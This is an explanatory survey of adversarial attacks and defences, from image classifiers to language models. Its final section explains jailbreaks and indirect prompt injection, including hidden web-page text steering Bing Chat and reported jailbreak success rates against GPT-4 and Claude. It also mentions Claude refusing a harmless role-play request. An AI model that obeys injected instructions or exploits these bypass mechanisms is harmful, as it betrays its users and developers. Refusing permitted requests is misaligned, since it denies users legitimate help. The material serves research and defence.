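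Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without moving any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part is the developer's problem, which is to find weights that keep even this worst-case loss low, on average over the data. Adversarial training approximates both:

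1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random change to each, within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD for several steps to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels, and update the weights in the usual way.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new attacks against the updated weights.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the change to an image that most increases the model's loss. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got very similar final losses, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better, though isolated points with higher loss could exist.

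Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on FGSM examples, which cut its error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets, networks trained this way learned to handle FGSM images and had no resistance to PGD. With PGD in the training loop, their CIFAR-10 network gave these results at a budget of 8/255:

| Test images | Accuracy |
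|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |

The last row shows how misleading a weak test can be. This network would have seemed almost immune if it had been attacked only with images made to fool an ordinary network.

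Adversarial training takes much more compute than normal training. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a normal training iteration takes the equivalent of about three forward passes. An attack step takes about two, because it needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. Ten attack steps and the final update therefore take about 23, nearly eight times as much as a normal iteration. If the software computes the weight gradients anyway, the factor is eleven. About nine times is a reasonable working estimate.

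Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The same network scored 95.2% on them after ordinary training, nearly eight points higher than after adversarial training. This drop would be expected from Ilyas and colleagues' account, because adversarial training discourages the network from using patterns that are helpful but easy to reverse. When they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, ordinary training on it produced a network with considerable resistance to attack. Accuracy doesn't fall on every task, however. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got slightly fewer errors on clean digits with adversarial training.

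Even in this early work, network size affected the results of adversarial training. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label, while larger ones reached a lower loss under attack. Mądry and colleagues reasoned that a decision boundary that keeps a margin around every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Later researchers used scaling laws to study how far the benefit of size extends.

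### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation than adversarial training. Some compressed or cleaned up images before classifying them, and others added randomness to the network. Gradient attacks often failed against these defences, and the researchers reported high robust accuracy, which is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

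Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defences from a single machine learning conference. Seven had mainly made the gradient useless to an attacker, leaving the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, with a different technique for each way of hiding the gradient:

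- A step such as JPEG compression has no useful gradient. They ran the real step in the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Because compression hardly changes an image, the approximation could simply be "no change".
- Random resizing makes the gradient differ from run to run. They averaged it over many random draws.
- Some defences run an image through a long optimisation loop before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes along the way. They rewrote the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer had to pass through the loop.

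One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly achieved 80% accuracy under attack. An attack using a smooth approximation of the encoding reduced this to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone. Another defence resized images randomly. Its inventors had called a stronger attack "computationally impossible", but the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

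The two defences that withstood these attacks were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close variant of it. However, Athalye and colleagues note that researchers had found adversarial training difficult to use on ImageNet, and that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

Most of the original tests lacked an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Defenders have the harder task because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences doesn't help much against attacks designed for the combination.

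Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- Some images survive even unlimited changes.

Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can hide its gradient without showing the usual signs.

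### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, so the field also needed a standard minimum test. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced one, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It has no settings for users to choose, so they can't weaken the test with a poor choice. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the earlier ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses no gradients.

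Ordinary PGD can fail when a network gives the right label a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss is then so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant makes the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein therefore gave one of their PGD versions a loss based on ratios of score differences, which such rescaling doesn't affect.

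In tests on more than 50 published models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard. It fixed the perturbation budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so that scores from different papers are comparable. It excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop, because no standard test is reliable for those, and it acknowledges that this may bias the ranking. The scores are upper bounds on robustness, since a better attack could lower them, and Croce and colleagues invite others to submit adaptive attacks.

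In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks on them. They conclude that such attacks cannot be fully automated. A good score against AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, is therefore a reason to take a defence seriously, but it doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

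By 2021 the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, trained with extra data, correctly classified 92.2% of unaltered images and 66.6% of attacked ones. This was a clear advance on Mądry and colleagues' 87.3% and 45.8%, especially as the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a harder test. The model still misclassified a third of the attacked images, although the task has only ten classes and some researchers consider the changes made to the images an unrealistic threat. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, newer robust models have narrowed the gap in accuracy on unaltered images, but it is still substantial, particularly on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset.

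### Why words are harder to search

Text models were vulnerable too. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) adapted the attacks on image classifiers to recurrent networks. The adapted attacks misled both networks that label a sequence and networks that turn one sequence into another.

The search is harder with words because an attacker can't change a word by 1/255. The gradient with respect to a word's embedding shows which direction would raise the loss, but a small step in that direction nearly always ends at a point that belongs to no word. The attacker has to jump to an actual word. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current word and $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

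$$L_{\text{new}} \approx L + (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_a} L$$

This estimate is useful for ranking candidates, but it is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. The attacker therefore has to run the model on the most promising candidates to see which work. Testing every combination is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, there are about $5 \times 10^{45}$ ways to fill ten positions. Adversarial training of language models also requires more computation, since every training step would need a search for adversarial examples.

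Readers can also see a replaced word, and it may change what the sentence means. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the label, so a classifier that changes its label hasn't been fooled. An adversarial example in the original sense needs a replacement that preserves the meaning for a human reader, which rules out many candidates.

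## Whether Transformers and larger vision models resist adversarial images

Most early research on adversarial images studied convolutional networks. When Vision Transformers matched their accuracy on ImageNet in 2020, researchers wanted to know whether Transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks, and larger models harder to fool than small ones.

### The first comparisons

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked about twenty published classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs each. They used the models as their developers had trained them, and none had gone through adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of images that some of the models still classified correctly under AutoAttack.

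| Model | Design | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.003 | Budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 46.6 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | Transformer with a ResNet in front | 27.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S | Transformer with attention in local windows | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 14.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
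| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | modernised convolutional | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At the smallest budget, 0.001, the plain ViTs scored roughly three times as high as the ResNets. But that budget is only about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked picture would round most of the change away. At 0.01, which is two and a half steps and still hard to see, every model in the table scored zero.

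Shao and colleagues think the ViTs' advantage comes from relying less on fine detail. They split each attack's changes into a smooth part and a fine-grained part, and added each part to the image separately. With an attack budget of 0.01, the fine-grained part left ViT-B/16 with 33.4% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d with 3.3%. The smooth part left them with 55.8% and 59.0%. Putting a ResNet in front of ViT-B/16 raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 75.7% to 84.0%, but cut its accuracy against the fine-grained part to 7.3%. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learn patterns that are useful but easy to reverse. However, Shao and colleagues filtered the changes after computing the attack, and an attack restricted to smooth changes from the start might have lowered every model's accuracy further.

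They also compared the models with a method that gives a guarantee instead of testing particular attacks. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label wins. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, then with high probability no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

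can alter the result. Length here is the measure $\lVert r \rVert_2$ that Szegedy and colleagues minimised, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is about 0.32. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, that allows a change of only 0.0008 per value. At a radius of 0.5, the guarantee covered correct labels for 39.7% of images with ViT-S/16 and 26.8% with ResNet-50. Both classifiers needed a separate network to remove the noise first, though, and this network was harder to train for the ResNets, which may account for part of the gap.

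Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, used more realistic budgets, about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. They tried six white-box attacks on ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are ResNets pre-trained on a large dataset. The two strongest attacks reduced every model's accuracy to 0%, including that of ViTs that classified 99% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Testing only with FGSM, the one-step attack, would have made the models look much more robust, since on CIFAR-10 the larger Big Transfer model kept 85.2% accuracy, ViT-L/16 kept 56.3% and the smaller ResNet kept 23.0%.

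### Matching size and training

Bai and colleagues objected that the models in such comparisons differed in size, training data and training method as well as architecture. Researchers had typically compared ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, to a ResNet-50 with 25 million. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data, and the models reached 76.9% and 76.8% accuracy on unaltered images.

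With a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%. They then trained both models adversarially at 4/255, with these results in percent:

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
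| DeiT-S (uses GELU) | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

ReLU and GELU are activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between a network's layers. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU, the usual choice in Transformers, is

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. It is close to ReLU for large numbers but has no corner. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, to compute the attack and to update the weights, and Bai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ReLU's corner makes it less effective. In this experiment, the activation function explains the whole of the Transformer's nine-point lead.

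Other parts of the training method didn't carry over between the designs. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimiser and without strong data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training images), its score against PGD fell by 8.4 points. The Transformer's optimiser made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse. Even DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% against a five-step PGD attack, because images that were both augmented and attacked were too hard for it to learn from. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes raised this to about 44%. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) recommends weak augmentation, a perturbation budget that grows during training and a strong penalty on large weights for XCiT, another Transformer design, whereas heavy augmentation and a smaller penalty work better in ordinary training.

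Shao and colleagues replied that a common training method can favour one design, so it is fairer to compare models that their developers have tuned individually. That is reasonable, but their own results show how much training matters. A DeiT-S that had also learned from a convolutional "teacher" kept 43.1% under AutoAttack at 0.001, almost double what Bai and colleagues found for a model of the same size. The two studies used different test images, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights are slightly disturbed, kept 59.8%. The ordinary ViT-B/16 kept 39.8%, although it was pre-trained on far more images.

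The matched test is therefore the better evidence about architecture, even though it covers only one pair of fairly small models. Attention may make the smallest changes to an image slightly less effective, though Swin-S did worse than the ResNets even at a budget of 0.001. Attention doesn't protect a model at the budgets researchers normally use.

### Attacks on patches and attention

An attacker can also completely replace a small part of an image, much like putting a sticker on a road sign. ViTs may handle this differently because a change inside one patch at first affects only one token, but attention can then spread it across the whole image in a single layer.

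Softmax also lets one token dominate. In a ViT with 196 patches and a class token, suppose that 196 of the 197 tokens have equal attention scores. The remaining token gets half of all the attention if its score is higher by

$$\ln 196 \approx 5.3$$

An attacker with access to the gradients could look for a patch that raises its own score in this way.

The available test compares Transformers with convolutional networks, though it doesn't target attention. Bai and colleagues used the Texture Patch Attack, which covers up to 10% of an image with four patches and optimises their patterns. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and ResNet-50 hadn't. With CutMix alone, the ResNet reached 49.1%, and with random distortions as well it reached 52.4%. It also beat DeiT-S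 by 5.6 points when the attack used ten patches. Training on images that contain pieces of other images evidently makes a network more resistant to patch attacks, whatever its architecture.

Mahmood and colleagues developed an attack that uses attention, after they found that ViTs and convolutional networks tend to fail on different images. On ImageNet, ViT-L/16 misclassified only 11.8% of the adversarial images computed on a Big Transfer model, while the Big Transfer model misclassified 34.3% of those computed on ViT-L/16. This suggested a simple defence in which a ViT and a Big Transfer model run together, so that an attacker has to fool both with the same change.

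The defence worked well against attackers who could only query the models or transfer adversarial images made with their own networks, and it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. It failed against an attacker who had the weights. Mahmood and colleagues broke it with the self-attention blended gradient attack, which combines the gradients of both models with information from the ViT's attention layers. The defence is therefore of little use for models whose weights are public.

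### Larger models without adversarial training

The ViTs that Shao and colleagues tested show no clear benefit from size. At a perturbation size of 0.001, ViT-S/16 did better than ViT-B/16, and ViT-L/16 fell between them. More pre-training data didn't help the convolutional networks they tested either. Under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images had 8.1% accuracy, and a similar network pre-trained on 100 million had 6.5%. The two ResNets in the table above, trained only on ImageNet, had 13 to 14%.

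A later study seems to contradict this. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an alteration. For a model with $N$ parameters, they fitted

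$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

in percent. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the success rate by about 13 percentage points. Larger models usually have more training data too, but a second formula that includes both factors still gives 12.5 points for size. It gives only half a point for a tenfold increase in data.

The conflict disappears once one looks at the alterations. Zimmerli and colleagues average over six categories:

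- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
- two sets of semi-transparent geometric masks
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- ImageNet-C, a collection of common corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes

These alterations were prepared in advance or drawn at random, and none was optimised against the model under test. Zimmerli and colleagues describe them as black-box attacks because they don't use a model's weights, but the black-box attack in AutoAttack queries the model and uses its outputs to adjust the changes it makes to an image. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future research.

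The two kinds of test therefore measure different things. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with label $y$, random or prepared alterations $t$ give an average error, while an optimised attack looks for the worst case:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(t(x)) \ne y]\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta) \ne y]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a small model fails on one in 100 of the possible alterations of an image, and a larger model fails on one in 1,000. The larger model's average error is ten times lower, but an attacker who can find one failure in each model still succeeds against both.

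In the mask tests, one CLIP model with 428 million parameters had an overall average attack success rate of 27.1%, but the most damaging of the 24 prepared alterations, a pattern of circles, fooled it on 83.0% of the images. Picking the most damaging alteration from a short list is a simple form of optimisation, and a gradient attack can choose from far more alterations.

The finding about size is still useful to anyone concerned about fog, poor cameras or unusual pictures, and it is consistent with ViT-22B's gains on difficult photographs. Architecture seems to matter too. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 did about equally well under optimised attack after the change of activation function, but DeiT-S scored nine points higher on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Bai and colleagues attributed most of this advantage to the Transformer's architecture and little to the training method.

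The 13-point figure is only a rough guide because the 36 models also differ in design and training. Four CLIP models with the same architecture and size had average success rates between 18.5% and 27.1%, depending on their training images. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate of all, 10.3%, and was trained on 142 million images, less than a hundredth of the number in the largest training set.

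Training on the type of alteration being tested can matter more than model size. In a test with ten classes and a dense mask, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.2%. After fine-tuning on images with a simpler mask, it scored 87.2%, slightly more than a DINOv2 model with over three times as many parameters. Six people averaged over 93%. The fine-tuned networks stayed accurate when the mask's shape or rotation changed, but not when its colours did.

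### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Adversarial training does prepare a model for the worst case, and researchers have tested whether it improves with scale as language modelling does. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 WideResNets, a wider version of the ResNet, on CIFAR-10. The networks had 36 to 266 million parameters. The team also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some models a million extra synthetic images. For the best models at each level of training computation $F$, they fitted

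$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times F^{0.01}$$

Ten times the computation multiplies the accuracy by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.023$, which would take a model from 60% to 61.4%. The best of their models reached 60.14% under AutoAttack at 8/255. At this rate, getting to the 71% that other researchers had already achieved would take over ten million times as much computation. (With an exponent rounded to a single digit, even the order of magnitude is doubtful.)

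Others had reached 71% without any such increase, so the formula describes these particular training methods better than it describes adversarial training in general. When Debenedetti and colleagues copied a published setup reported to reach 63.58%, they got 59.92%. They also found that models trained with synthetic data gained more from additional computation than models trained without it.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more synthetic data. Image generators produced up to 100 million pictures in the style of CIFAR-10 for each of several training sets. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, and adapted the formula from the Chinchilla study:

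$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$L$ is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training images. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Poor synthetic images raise the loss that remains even with unlimited data.

With good synthetic images, increasing parameters and data at about the same rate worked best, as in language modelling. The earlier record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A model with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, about a point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then used a larger budget to reach 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. This took more than 10²¹ operations, a large amount for a task with ten classes and images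 of 32 by 32 pixels.

Better planning and more data improved robustness, but the formula predicts that the gains won't continue for long. Even with unlimited, perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly three million times as many as GPT-3's training. The exact number is unreliable because it is a long extrapolation from their experiments, which together used a little over 10²² operations. But it would have to be too high by several orders of magnitude for scaling alone to be practical.

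### When the attack changes what people see

Human accuracy is itself only about 90%, which is odd because the changes to the images are supposed to be harmless. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of the research team the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had misclassified, and they classified about 64% correctly on average. This gives a human accuracy of 90.46% on the full set, assuming people would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly.

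Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. A picture labelled as a horse might now look like another animal, or like nothing in particular. The team classed 727 images as invalid for this reason, based on answers from the three people and from GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Excluding all the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

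This makes sense if robust networks rely on features that people also use. An attack must then alter those features to fool the network, and a change of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to turn a small picture into a picture of something else. To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a model would then have to give labels that people consider wrong.

The human figure is much less certain than the network's, though. It comes from three people who worked on the project, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so some of their errors come from CIFAR-10's poor resolution rather than the attack. The attack also targeted the network, so the comparison doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them. The invalid data doesn't explain most of the network's errors, because about 1,900 of the 2,629 images still showed the right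 object.

### Adversarial training with a billion parameters

Neither set of scaling laws covers Vision Transformers or full-sized photographs. Until 2024, the largest adversarially trained models for ImageNet had about 200 million parameters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised this to a billion parameters and trained on over a billion web images.

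They reduced the compute this needs by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks. In their default method, a ViT first trains on images of 112 by 112 pixels, which have a quarter as many patches as full-size images of 224 by 224 pixels, with one attack step per image. The model then trains briefly at full size with three attack steps. The table shows how much accuracy ViT-B/16 loses on ImageNet with this method. All four models in the table went through the final full-size stage.

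| Image width in the first stage | Relative computation | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |

The short final stage is essential. Without it, the model trained at 112 pixels scored only 39.3% against PGD. Using two or three attack steps in the first stage made almost no difference to the final result.

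Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues borrowed CLIP's training method. They froze a pretrained text encoder and trained the image encoder to match each image with its caption, even after an attack had changed the image to make the matching fail.

The largest model from Wang and colleagues, a ViT-g/14, kept 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. The model they released scores 83.9% on unaltered images, several points below the 90% that ordinary training achieves with a similar ViT. It also resists attacks it wasn't trained against. It keeps 70.4% accuracy when the attacker can change some pixels a lot but must keep the total length of the change (its L2 norm) below 2. When the limit is instead 75 on the sum of the sizes of all the changes (the L1 norm), it keeps 46.7%.

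This result is the strongest evidence that large vision models can be made more robust, and the gain is far bigger than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. One likely reason is that ImageNet had more room for improvement, because nobody had yet tried adversarial training there with so much data. Model size, data and length of training all grew together, so we can't tell from the headline result how much of the gain came from adding parameters. The model still misclassifies 29% of photographs after a change that most people wouldn't notice.

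Later progress has been slower. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% on ImageNet by enlarging both the model and a set of synthetic images. They had to deal with a training loss that swung up and down and led the model to overfit to the attacks. Their score is half a point higher than the 2024 result, which would be a difference of 27 images on the 5,000 test images that Wang and colleagues used.

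## Prompts as a route of attack on language models

An adversarial image can make a classifier choose the wrong label from a fixed list. A prompt gives an attacker more control, because the text a language model reads also determines which task it performs. GPT-3 could switch tasks after a few examples, but users had to find the examples or wording that produced what they wanted. In 2022 OpenAI made prompting much easier with instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model to follow plain requests.

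Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that 45.6% of a sample of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text and only 3.5% asked it to classify something. Someone who attacks such a model usually wants it to use an ability it has in a way that its developer or user would forbid, rather than to make a mistake.

### How a model learns to follow and to refuse

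OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text, and on a web page one question may simply lead to another. Ouyang and colleagues changed its behaviour in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
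3. On 31,000 further prompts, reinforcement learning adjusted the main model so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each answer a single number $r$. For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer $w$ to answer $l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 such pairs.

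In the third step, the model $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $\pi_0$ is the model after the first step and $z$ is ordinary pre-training text. The logarithm of the ratio penalises the model for drifting from $\pi_0$. OpenAI added the last term, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, because reinforcement learning had lowered some test scores.

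The contractors preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3.

Refusal training uses much the same methods. Human raters or another model score refusals higher when a request falls into a forbidden category, and training makes such refusals more likely. InstructGPT had little refusal training because OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training, even for potentially harmful requests. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had much more, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

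A refusal of this kind is a learned response, stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. The withheld knowledge remains in the model, so an attacker only needs an input that doesn't trigger the refusal.

### Who attacks whom

An application built on a language model usually involves three parties: the developer who writes its standing instructions (the system message), the user, and the outsiders who wrote the web pages, emails or files that the model reads. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the second term. (Some researchers also call it prompt injection, of the direct kind, when users type the hostile instruction themselves.)

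| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the attack | the user | anyone who can place text where the model will read it |
| Whose wishes it overrides | the developer's | usually the user's |
| Attacker's access | a conversation with the model | often none |
| Typical harm | advice on committing a crime | private emails sent to a stranger |

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated injections against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and against code-completion tools. Text on a web page could influence the assistant in Microsoft's browser even when the reader could not see the text. The possible harms the researchers list include theft of personal data, links to fraudulent sites, distorted summaries and loss of service. An assistant that both reads and sends email could also spread an injection to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

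Refusal training does little against this. Forwarding an email is an ordinary action, wrong here only because the wrong person asked for it. The model would have to track who wrote each instruction, although it receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. (This is Alexander Wei, who is not the Wei of the paper on emergent abilities.)

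The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a request in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. The model may then answer because the other goals outweigh the goal of refusing.

The second is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pre-training did. For instance, a model may have learned to read an unusual encoding from web text but seen only ordinary sentences in its refusal training. It can then interpret a harmful request in that encoding but fail to refuse it.

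Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks and tested them, along with some popular ones from the internet, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their 32 harmful requests came from the developers' own safety tests. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude none. The most effective combination of methods raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and for every request, at least one method worked on each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best methods worked 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

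Some evidence also supports the proposed mechanism. When one attack based on competing objectives set conditions that made refusal difficult, GPT-4 answered a quarter of the requests. It answered none when Wei and colleagues reversed those conditions. But they had no access to the models' weights or training data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described this explanation as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood.

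Patching one kind of attack at a time didn't work well. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it on them, but it remained vulnerable to other methods. It also refused a harmless request phrased as a role-play. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that automated search can find attack strings that transfer between models, so people don't have to invent every attack by hand.

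### Would a larger model solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not. Competing objectives come from what developers train for, whatever the model's size, and a larger model learns more skills that safety training may miss. Their comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the larger GPT-4 gives the percentage of requests that each model answered:

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
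|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3 | 3 |
| Most effective role-play | 97 | 75 |
| Hostile system message | 88 | 53 |
| Encoded request and answer | 3 | 34 |
| At least one method works | 100 | 100 |

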